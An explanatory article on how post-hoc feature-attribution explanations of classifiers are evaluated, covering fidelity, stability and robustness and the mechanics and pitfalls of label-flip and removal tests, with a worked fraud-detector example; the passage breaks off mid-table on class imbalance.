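# Fidelity, Stability and Robustness: How Post-Hoc Explanations of AI Models Are Scored, and What Label-Flip Tests Measure

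## Post-hoc explanations and the three questions asked of them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might label a card payment "fraud" or "legitimate", or sort a photograph into one of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers learn their rule from examples, and a large model's rule consists of millions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of reasons. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training by a separate procedure that accounts for a prediction without changing the model. The most common kind, an attribution, gives each input feature (a column in a table, a word, a patch of an image) a number for its contribution to one prediction. Developers use attributions to find faults in a model, and doctors can use them to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. US creditors must give reasons when they refuse a loan, and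 *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses proposals to generate those reasons in this way.

A classifier usually has three outputs, each computed from the one before. The score is a number that can take any value, the probability squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the label is the class that the program announces. A small invented fraud detector shows all three. It reads three yes/no features of a payment, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: *a*, whether the payment comes from a country new to the customer; *b*, whether the customer paid online; *c*, whether the customer paid at night. Its score is

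$$z = -2 + 3a + b + 0.5c$$

and its label is "fraud" when *z* is above 0. The probability of fraud is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals one half exactly at *z* = 0.

A payment with *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 has a score of 2.5, a probability of about 0.92 and the label "fraud". With all three features at 0, the score is −2, so the features together raise it by 4.5, and the natural attribution is 3 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*. All three contribute to this payment's score, but only *a* decides its label. Without *b* and *c* the score is still 1 and the label stays "fraud", whereas without *a* the score is −0.5 and the label becomes "legitimate".

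### How the methods get their numbers

Post-hoc explanation methods are meant for models whose formulas are too large to read. Most of these methods work by running the model on altered copies of the input.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a model's prediction without looking inside the model. It makes thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of features switched off, and records the model's output on every copy. A word is switched off by setting its count to zero, and a patch of an image by turning it grey. LIME then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and the formula's coefficients are the attribution. To keep the result readable, LIME first picks a limited number of features and fits coefficients only for those. With 5,000 copies, explaining one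 prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop; one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Because the copies are random, a second run may fit different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to this source of uncertainty.

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory, how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of players and the prediction in the place of the payoff. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and noting how much the output moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average step over all possible orders:

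$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* features, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it is given only the features in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. The fraud detector's features can be ordered in six ways. If *v* is the score, *a* adds 3 in every order. If *v* is the probability, *a* adds 0.61 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes last, and the average over all six orders is 0.59.

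The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call exact computation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore draws random subsets and estimates the values with a weighted linear fit, much as LIME does but with weights that lead to Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, a faster algorithm computes exact values without sampling subsets. Few models accept blank inputs, so features left out of a subset still need values. SHAP commonly takes these from a background set of training examples and averages the outputs, so the results depend on the background set as well as on the subsets.

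Gradient methods look inside the model. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly, and a neural network can supply the gradients for all features in one backward pass. Taken alone, the gradient can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline *x′* that stands for the absence of all features, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input *x*:

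$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output *F* at the input and at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough. The calculation is deterministic, but some related methods use randomness. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, and GradientSHAP draws its baselines at random from the data.

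Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients give identical attributions for the fraud detector's score but different ones for the probability, even with the same payment and the same all-zero baseline.

| Output explained | Method | *a* | *b* | *c* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Shapley values or integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability | Shapley values | 0.594 | 0.143 | 0.068 | 0.805 |
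| Probability | Integrated gradients | 0.537 | 0.179 | 0.089 | 0.805 |
| Label (1 for "fraud") | Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All of these rows are correct. The two middle rows divide the same total by different rules, and the last row confirms that the label does not depend on *b* or *c*.

### Masking and the replacement value

Masking a feature means simulating its removal by putting another value, called the replacement value, in its place. The replacement value can be zero, the feature's mean in the training data, random noise, a blurred version of the image, or a special token that stands for a missing word. The choice can change which features rank highest.

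Suppose that in the training data 10 percent of payments come from a new country, 80 percent are online and 10 percent happen at night. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. The contributions to the score are 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for *a*, 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for *b* and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for *c*. With zero as the replacement value *b* came second, and now *c* does, although the detector and the payment are the same. The first attribution compares the payment with one that has none of the three features, and the second compares it with an average payment. Being online does little to distinguish a payment from the average when most payments are online. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want studies to report the assumptions along with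 the numbers.

A second difficulty with masking is that a masked input is often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on it may mean little. For example, masking can produce a payment that is 10 percent from a new country, or a photograph with a grey patch in the shape of a dog's ear. Neither occurs in real payments or camera photographs. This problem can affect any method or test that relies on masking.

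### Fidelity, stability and robustness

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually relied on. The user wants to know whether the detector really used these features. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations, includes two demands in this concept: the explanation should name the right features, and it should leave out none that mattered.

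The question of stability is how closely an explanation repeats when the method is run again on the same input. If an analyst runs LIME twice on the same payment and gets "country, online" the first time and "country, night" the second, the explanation is unstable. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same explanation every time by construction.

Robustness concerns a different comparison, between two inputs that are almost the same. It is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. If the detector also read the amount, a user might ask: would a payment of 201 euros get nearly the same explanation as one of 200? Usually it should, but not always. If the model itself reacts sharply between 200 and 201, a faithful explanation has to change as well, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*

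A procedure that always listed the features in alphabetical order, regardless of the model, would be perfectly stable and robust but worthless as an explanation. For this reason, Dembinsky and colleagues treat fidelity as the foundation and stability and robustness as important additions. Research has favored fidelity even more than that ordering suggests. They sort the published metrics into 41 groups, of which 18 directly concern fidelity and only two concern whether an explanation is repeatable.

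Fidelity is easy to confuse with three other things, one of which is the model's accuracy. A fraud detector that flags honest customers can have a perfectly faithful explanation, which describes how the detector reached the wrong result.

Another question is whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what a person would expect. *Evaluating Explainability*, a US Food and Drug Administration framework (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), describes a flawed classifier that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the scan. An explanation that highlights the background looks absurd to a radiologist but is right about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. LIME highlighted the word "Posting", which has nothing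 to do with either subject but appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, 99 percent of them in the "Atheism" class. If they had rejected this explanation as implausible, they would have missed the flaw in the classifier.

The third is a surrogate's local fit. A surrogate, such as LIME's linear formula, is a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" to mean how closely the surrogate matches the original near the input. A close match is good evidence, but a surrogate can match the original's outputs without matching its reasons. Suppose every payment from a new country is also in a foreign currency. A surrogate fitted to those payments could reproduce each of the detector's outputs from the currency, even though the detector doesn't use currency. Dembinsky and colleagues list agreement in output and agreement in inner reasoning as separate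 metrics, and found 34 publications for the first and three for the second.

### The same words for different measurements

Research papers often use these terms interchangeably, so their labels may not match the definitions given here. Subhash and colleagues note that one work may call a property robustness while another calls it stability or fidelity. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, defines its "robustness metrics" as measures of "stability" under small changes to the input. The "perturbation stability" score in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also concerns robustness, because it adds slight random noise to the input. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), "stability" refers to the spread of a feature's scores over repeated runs, although much of the earlier work it reviews under that heading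 altered the input. LIME's inventors describe their method as fairly "robust" to sampling noise, which is a claim about stability as defined here.

"Consistency" is even more ambiguous. Lago and colleagues use it to mean similar explanations for similar inputs, while Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean the same explanation on repeated runs. For Lundberg and Lee, it is a rule comparing two models: if a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not be lower in the second. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine text, images and other data, says that authors often use "stability" and "robustness" interchangeably. It then describes a "stability" metric for rumour detection that compares feature rankings across cross-validation folds. Each fold normally uses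 a model trained on a different part of the data, so that metric fits neither definition.

The formula settles the matter where the name does not. The measure that *DocXEval* uses, max-sensitivity, is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \|E(f,x') - E(f,x)\|$$

where *E*(*f*, *x*) is the explanation of model *f* at input *x*, and *r* limits how far the altered input *x′* may lie from the original. The two explanations inside the bars belong to the same model and to different inputs, so the formula measures robustness. With the same model and the same input on both sides, and only the random draws different, it would measure stability. If *f* itself changes from one side to the other, the number is about retraining or about a comparison of models.

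### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can check a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with the true ones, but they usually have no true explanation to compare an explanation with. A bank's records show which payments turned out to be fraudulent, but not why the detector flagged a payment. Fraud experts could only give their own reasons, so comparing an explanation with those would measure its plausibility. The three-feature detector is an exception because its weights are visible, but even there the "right" attribution depended on the output and the replacement value. Researchers can also build artificial tasks in which they know what the model ought to use, though a trained model may still reach the answer another way.

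Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate their own method, integrated gradients. If masking the pixels that an attribution ranks highest barely changes the model's score, the attribution may be wrong, or the model may be behaving oddly. If the score falls a long way, the attribution may be right, or the altered image may be unlike anything the network has seen. They reported that no empirical test they could think of told these possibilities apart, and they chose to justify their method by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Axioms can be used to rule out methods that break them, but not to check whether a particular explanation of a payment is true of the detector.

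Most researchers in the field have continued to test explanations, using indirect tests. They treat an explanation as a prediction of how the model will behave, then check whether the prediction is correct. If the detector relied on *a*, masking *a* should matter more than masking *c*. This holds for the example payment. Masking *a* by replacing it with zero changes the label from "fraud" to "legitimate". Masking *c* the same way only lowers the score from 2.5 to 2 and the probability from about 0.92 to about 0.88, so the label stays "fraud". The label-flip rate is how often the label changes when this test is repeated over many inputs.

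## Removal tests: how a label-flip rate is measured

A label-flip test needs a trained model, an explanation method, a set of test inputs and a number *k*. It runs as follows:

1. Run the model on an input and note the label.
2. Run the explanation method on the same input and pick the top-k features, which are the *k* features with the highest attributions.
3. Mask those features and leave the rest of the input alone.
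4. Run the model on the masked input. If the label has changed, count a flip.
5. Do the same for every test input. The label-flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of inputs.
6. Repeat for several values of *k*.
7. Repeat the whole test with *k* randomly chosen features in place of the top *k*. This is the random control, and it shows how many flips any removal would cause.

The model stays the same throughout, and the tester doesn't need the true labels. As a formula, the rate is

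$$\mathrm{Flip}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i) \neq \hat y(x_i \setminus T_k(x_i))\big]$$

where *ŷ*(*x*) is the model's label for input *x*, *T*ₖ(*x*) is the set of top-k features, and *x* \ *T* is the input with the features in *T* masked. The bracket counts as 1 when the labels differ and as 0 when they agree. A high rate counts in favor of the explanation.

A companion test masks everything except the top *k*:

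$$\mathrm{Keep}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i) \neq \hat y(T_k(x_i))\big]$$

Here *ŷ*(*T*ₖ(*x*)) is the label when only the top features keep their values. A low rate is better in this test, because the features that determined the label should be enough to reproduce it.

The fraud detector labels a payment "fraud" exactly when *a* = 1. A correct attribution ranks *a* first for all of these payments, so with *k* = 1 and zero as the replacement value, masking the top feature flips every fraud case. A random single feature is *a* one time in three, so the random control flips one fraud case in three. Keeping only *a* flips nothing, while keeping one random feature flips two cases in three. (Legitimate payments never flip in this test, because zeros can only lower the score, so the rate over all payments depends on the class mix.)

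The useful measure is the gap between the flip rates for the top features and the control, here 67 percentage points. A flip rate of 40 percent would be impressive if random removal flipped only 5 percent of the labels, but not if it also flipped 40 percent. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses such a control, masking the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent of features by attribution, then the same number of random ones. It averages the results over the six levels and three random seeds. On every data set, masking by attribution lowered the model's performance more than random masking did.

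An explanation method can also score worse than random removal. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) tested VGG-16, a standard image network, on photographs whose pixels were masked either in random order or in the order given by GradCAM, a method that draws heat maps over the image. The network's accuracy fell faster with the random order. Read literally, this result means that a random ranking explains the network better than GradCAM does, a conclusion that Wang and Wang reject. One likely reason for the result is that random masking damages the whole picture, while the pixels GradCAM ranks highest lie close together. The two orders therefore cause different kinds of damage even when the same number of pixels is removed, and the network saw neither kind in training.

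### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Researchers who study graph neural networks, which read items joined by links, such as scientific papers that cite one another, use the same pair of tests under other names. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, defines Fidelity+ as the difference in accuracy, or in predicted probability, before and after masking the important features. Fidelity− is the same difference when only the important features remain. The accuracy version of Fidelity+ is

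$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i)=y_i\big]-\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i\setminus T_k(x_i))=y_i\big]\Big)$$

and Fidelity− has *T*ₖ(*x*) in place of *x* \ *T*ₖ(*x*).

Fidelity+ depends on the choice of *y*. *GNNShap* (2024) notes that *y* can be either the true class or the class the model predicted, and uses the predicted class because the aim is to explain the model's behavior. With the predicted class, the first bracket is always 1, and Fidelity+ is exactly the label-flip rate. With the true class, Fidelity+ is the fall in accuracy, so changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right, and masking turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 15 points, but 25 labels change.

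*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also uses the true class but sums the absolute values of the differences, so they no longer cancel. With two classes, the result is again the label-flip rate, because every flip makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. With more classes, the sum still leaves out changes from one wrong label to another.

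Recent papers still use the accuracy version. *GRAFT* (2026) reports the fall in accuracy after masking the top 20 features for 52 combinations of data set and network design. Depending on the design, accuracy fell by 0.108 to 0.194 on Cora, a citation network, and by 0.010 to 0.031 on Chameleon, which comes from Wikipedia. The share of labels that changed must be at least as large as the fall in accuracy, and could be much larger.

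*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists the same counts under another pair of names. Its "probability of necessity" is the share of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed, which is a label-flip rate. Its "probability of sufficiency" is the share whose prediction stays the same when only the explanation is kept, which is one minus the flip rate of the keep-only test.

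An explanation should do well on both tests, and *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula that combines them into one score:

$$\frac{2\times \mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}\times(1-\mathrm{Fidelity}^{-})}{\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}+(1-\mathrm{Fidelity}^{-})}$$

The survey defines the formula for probabilities, but it also works for label flips. In the fraud cases, naming *a* scores 1, and naming a random feature scores one third. The formula is a harmonic mean, so an explanation that completely fails either test scores zero, however well it does on the other.

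### From pixel flipping to security classifiers

These removal tests began with images. Most current versions resemble pixel flipping, which Samek and colleagues introduced in 2016, according to Wang and Wang. The tester masks pixels in descending order of attribution and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls. Later researchers did the same with words, or inserted pixels instead of deleting them.

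Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, applied removal tests to computer security and scored them by counting labels. LEMNA is an explanation method related to LIME, but it fits several linear formulas instead of one and can push neighbouring features towards similar weights, which suits program code. They tested it on two kinds of classifier, both at least 98.6 percent accurate. One reads program code 200 bytes at a time and marks where each function begins. The other uses 135 features of a PDF file to decide whether the file is malicious.

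Guo and colleagues ran three tests. The feature deduction test masks the selected features of an input. The feature augmentation test copies the selected features' values into a random input of the opposite class. The synthetic test keeps the selected features and fills in everything else with random values. In each test they measured the share of altered inputs that the model gave the original input's label, so for feature deduction the label-flip rate is 100 percent minus that share.

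Masking the top 5 of the 200 bytes flipped at least 75 percent of the function-start labels, and masking the top 35 flipped almost all of them. One of the function-start detectors also went through all three tests with 25 features. The deduction test flipped 94.2 percent of labels, 93.9 percent of the augmented inputs took on the label of the input whose features were copied, and 98.0 percent of the synthetic inputs kept the original label. For the PDF classifier, copying five features into a file of the opposite class changed its label in 75 percent of cases.

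Guo and colleagues compared LEMNA with LIME and a random control, and LEMNA beat both by a wide margin. The control also showed that LIME did no better than random selection on the PDF classifier, which a comparison with LEMNA alone would not have revealed. They attributed LIME's poor result to the sparse features of PDF files, which make the classifier's boundary too jagged for a single linear formula.

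A later comparison reversed that result. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, rebuilt the PDF classifier along with three other security systems and tested six explanation methods on them. Their measure, descriptive accuracy, is the score that the model still gives to its original class *c* once the top *k* features are gone:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f(x \mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0)_c$$

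They plotted it against *k* and took the area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. How they removed features depended on the type of data. In two systems they set features to zero. In an Android malware detector they replaced instructions with one that does nothing, and in a system that looks for vulnerable source code they replaced tokens with zero vectors.

On the PDF classifier, integrated gradients scored 0.206, LIME 0.257, LEMNA 0.405 and SHAP 0.565. LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four systems. It is unclear why the two studies disagree. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA with three linear formulas instead of the six that Guo and colleagues had used. But when Guo and colleagues reduced the number from six to four on a function-start detector, the share of surviving labels rose only from 5.79 to 5.80 percent. The measures also differ, since one counts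 labels and the other tracks a score. A method's rank in a removal test can depend on who implemented it and what they measured.

Many language models contain an attention layer, which gives each word or sentence a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. People often read the largest weights as an explanation. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used label flips to test this reading. They trained classifiers that sort questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings, then set individual attention weights to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the label changed.

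In Serrano and Smith's main models, the last attention layer assigns weights to sentences. On questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label 9.2 percent of the time, against 1.8 percent for a random sentence, so the top weight carries some information. But in 84 to 90 percent of cases across the four data sets, neither removal changed the label, even though the Yahoo texts average only about six sentences. Serrano and Smith's partial explanation is that several sentences in a question about sport may signal the label "sport", and any one of them is enough.

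They therefore stopped fixing *k*. Instead, they removed items from the top of a ranking until the label flipped, and recorded the fraction removed. A good ranking should flip the label after few removals. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients did better still. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, the gradient ranking flipped the label with a smaller set of items than the attention ranking for more than half of the test inputs. In all 16, the gradient ranking found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. When a smaller set was enough, the attention ranking can't have put the decisive items first.

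Many flips also came very late, in some models only after nearly everything had been removed. They came much sooner in models without an encoder. A recurrent encoder, which reads the whole text before attention is applied, seems to spread the evidence from a few words across many positions, so removing a few positions changes little. Serrano and Smith left out inputs whose label never changed. They also warn that flips are probably too coarse a signal for tasks such as translation, where so many outputs are possible that almost any removal could change the model's output.

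### A flip-rate comparison on wearable sensors

A recent medical study shows that these rates are hard to interpret. In *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) used wristbands to record heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature from 14 people while they lay down and while they stepped. A classifier had to use 30 seconds of data to tell whether a person was lying down or stepping.

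They compared three pairs of model and explanation. In the first, their own method splits each signal into components with a medical meaning, such as the average heart rate above a baseline, and identifies which ones a recurrent network needs. The second fits a linear model to averages of the same components and uses its weights as the explanation. The third uses SHAP to explain a neural network that takes the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each signal. They masked values by replacing them with the training mean, which keeps the signals physically plausible.

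| Features masked | Component method | Linear concept model | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 27.9% |
| Top 2 | 52.0% | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| Top 3 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 55.5% |
| All "unimportant" ones | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Kuschel and colleagues describe the rates near 50 percent as chance level. The two states are equally common, so a model that gives every masked recording the same label will change about half of its labels. By this reading, each of the two concept-based methods found the decisive feature on its first attempt, and SHAP found it on its third.

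The comparison may understate how well SHAP identified the features the network relies on. SHAP's top three features overall were the minimum, mean and maximum heart rate, which all carry nearly the same information. Masking the minimum leaves the network with the other two. In the concept-based methods, a single component holds the heart-rate level, so masking it removes all of that information at once. SHAP's flip rate jumps from 29.5 to 55.5 percent at the third feature, as one would expect if SHAP had correctly identified three redundant features from the start. The three explanations also describe different models, with accuracies of 99.0, 81.1 and 95.4 percent, and the published results include no random control.

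The last row of the table is a keep-only test, which favors the component method because that method searches for the smallest set of components that keeps the model's output within 0.01 of the original. A near-zero flip rate after masking the other components mostly confirms that the search worked.

In their second task, detecting epileptic seizures from 37 patients' wristbands, the order of the methods changed. With one to six features masked, the flip rate rose from 9.7 to 38.2 percent for the component method and from 36.1 to 46.7 percent for SHAP. Kuschel and colleagues suggest that the network behind their own method, here a transformer, is more robust and relies on several components together. This may well be true, and it means that a low flip rate has at least two possible causes. The explanation may name the wrong features, or the model may not depend on any small group of features,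 and the flip rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Measures that use the probability

A flip count reduces each test to a yes or no. The main alternative records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the top features are deleted, and sufficiency is the fall when only they are kept. Sarpong and Commey credit DeYoung and colleagues with codifying the pair. For predicted class *ŷ*,

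$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y\mid x) - p(\hat y\mid x\setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y\mid x) - p(\hat y\mid T_k)$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The fraud detector's example payment, with all three features present, gives these values:

| Features masked | Score | Probability of "fraud" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.924 | fraud |
| *a* | −0.5 | 0.378 | legitimate |
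| *a* and *b* | −1.5 | 0.182 | legitimate |
| *c* | 2 | 0.881 | fraud |
| *b* and *c* | 1 | 0.731 | fraud |
| All | −2 | 0.119 | legitimate |

For the explanation "*a*", comprehensiveness is about 0.55 and sufficiency about 0.19. The label did not flip in the keep-only test, but the sufficiency figure shows that *b* and *c* contributed to the model's confidence.

Published versions of the test differ in ways that affect how their numbers compare. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) masks the five features with the largest SHAP values and reports the average fall as "fidelity at k". *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) averages over five lengths, from 1 to 50 percent of the text. It also subtracts the fall from 1 to compute sufficiency, so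 higher scores are better, and rescales both measures by the model's output on an empty input.

Masking a feature can also make the model more confident, because some features count against the predicted class. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) found many such cases in models that answer questions about pictures. Removing the tenth of the image regions with the highest attention weights often raised the probability of the original answer. These regions affected the model's output, but it would be wrong to present them as reasons for the answer. A label-flip test counts such a rise as no flip. The fidelity formula in *GNNShap* takes the absolute value of the change in probability, so a rise of 0.2 scores the same as a fall of 0.2.

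A tester can also mask features one after another and plot the probability after each step, instead of choosing one *k*. The probability should drop early when the most relevant features are masked first, and stay high until late when the least relevant are masked first. For the example payment, the first order gives 0.924, 0.378, 0.182, 0.119 and the second gives 0.924, 0.881, 0.731, 0.119. With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the areas under the two curves are 0.36 and 0.71. The difference, 0.35, is called the degradation score. The score has a built-in random control, since random rankings score zero on average because reversing one gives another random ranking.

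*MambaLIFT* (2026) uses this score to evaluate a new explanation method for an image network on 1,000 held-out pictures. It runs the test twice, replacing pixels first with the mean colour and then with values from a blurred copy of the image. The method scored higher than integrated gradients both times. Repeating the test is a sensible precaution because the ranking of explanation methods can change with the replacement value, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows.

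Label flips can also be plotted as a curve. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deletes text in 20 steps of 5 percent each and records how often the label has changed. It argues for counting flips instead of measuring changes in probability. Value Zeroing, one of the explanation methods it tests, computes attributions by setting features to zero and measuring the effect, so a test that zeroes features and measures the change in probability should favor it almost by definition. Counting flips weakens this advantage because the count depends on whether the label changes, not on the size of the change in probability.

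### Margin, redundancy and the choice of *k*

The flip count's most obvious weakness is its dependence on the decision boundary. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 is not counted, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is counted as a flip. The rate therefore depends on how close the inputs lie to the boundary, which has nothing to do with the explanation. A very confident model will have a low flip rate even if every attribution is right.

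*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tests a model that plans delivery routes by masking the top-ranked feature and checking whether the model's decision changes. For one network design, the decision changed 47 percent of the time with trained weights and 27 percent of the time after those weights were replaced with random ones. The log-probability of the original choice fell by an average of 6.18 for the trained network and 0.01 for the random one. The random network's choices therefore lost only about 1 percent of their probability, yet more than a quarter of them changed, presumably because its options were nearly tied. The paper warns against comparing networks by flip rate alone. The flip rate also did little to distinguish explanation methods, as three gradient-based methods came within 0.02 of one another.

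Redundancy causes the opposite error, making the test miss features that matter. Suppose a simpler detector raises an alarm if *a* or *b* is present, and a payment has both. Masking either one alone leaves the alarm on because the other is still present, so at *k* = 1 the flip rate is zero for both, the same as for a feature the detector never uses. Masking both, at *k* = 2, raises it to 100 percent. The keep-only test does better here, since keeping either *a* or *b* preserves the alarm and keeping an unused feature doesn't. But it fails on a detector that needs both *a* and *b*, because keeping only one always turns the alarm off. Masking either one flips every case for that detector, so there is a practical reason to report both tests.

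Removal tests can fail to distinguish a feature the model uses from one it ignores. In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe a model that outputs 1 when *x*₁ − *x*₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise, ignoring *x*₃. Suppose all three features equal 1 and masking replaces a feature with zero. Whichever features are masked, the difference never exceeds 1 and the output stays at 0, so any test based on these maskings treats *x*₁ the same as *x*₃. To address this, they sample similar inputs, including some where masking does change the output, and estimate the probability that a feature was both necessary and sufficient for the change.

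The result also depends on *k*, often heavily. In the fraud cases, removing the top-ranked features flips 100 percent of labels at every *k*, while the random control flips 33, 67 and then 100 percent as *k* increases. The gap therefore shrinks from 67 points to 33 to zero, although the explanation is equally good at each *k*. In the lying-or-stepping task of Kuschel and colleagues, SHAP trails the component method by 22 points at *k* = 2 but leads it by 5 at *k* = 3, so a researcher who reported only one *k* could choose which method looked better.

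Reporting how many removals it takes to change each prediction, as Serrano and Smith did, is more informative. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) does this for a system that predicts share prices from news articles. Of 192 predictions, 10.4 percent changed when a single article was removed. The median prediction needed ten removals, and nearly half needed more than ten. The paper uses these figures to decide which predictions to trust less, which is a legitimate use of the same procedure to assess the model.

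Zhao and Aletras avoid a cut-off by including every word in the test. They object that ordinary deletion treats all of the top *k* words alike, even if the first has ten times the attribution of the last. Their "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency randomly blank out parts of each word's internal vector, in proportion to the word's attribution.

### Other measurements called "flip rate"

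Two recent papers use the term for something else entirely. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), the flip rate is the share of texts whose most important word changes after a small alteration to the text:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}_1(x_i)\neq \mathrm{top}_1(\tilde x_i)\big]$$

where *x̃* is the altered text. The formula looks much like the one for label flips, but it compares two explanations instead of two labels. It measures robustness, and a low value is the good one.

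*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses "flip" to mean a reversal in the ranking of two features between one trained model and another. Across 50 models trained on a breast cancer data set, the highest flip rate for any pair of features was 0.5, so each feature in that pair was equally likely to rank above the other. A label-flip rate of 0.5 would instead mean that masking the top features changed half of the model's predictions.

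## How class imbalance changes a label-flip rate

A label-flip rate is an average over all test inputs, so it depends on how many of them fall into each class. For a model with two classes, positive and negative, the rate splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Flip} = p\,F_1 + (1-p)\,F_0$$

Here *p* is the share of inputs that the model labels positive before masking, *F*₁ is the flip rate among those inputs, and *F*₀ is the flip rate among the inputs it labels negative. A better explanation can change *F*₁ and *F*₀ but not *p*, which depends on the model and the inputs the tester chose.

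When an explanation of the fraud detector is correct, masking the top feature with zero flips every fraud case and no legitimate ones, so *F*₁ is 100 percent, *F*₀ is zero and the overall rate is *p*. The same explanation of the same detector therefore scores 50 percent if half of the test payments are flagged, but 5 percent if only 5 percent are. The random control also falls, from 16.7 to 1.7 percent, so the explanation's lead over it shrinks from 33 percentage points to 3.

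Imbalance can also reverse the ranking of two explanation methods. Suppose method X does very well on fraud cases, and method Y does less well on those but slightly better on legitimate payments:

| Method | Fraud cases flipped | Legitimate cases flipped | Overall, 50% fraud | Overall, 5% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 9.25% |
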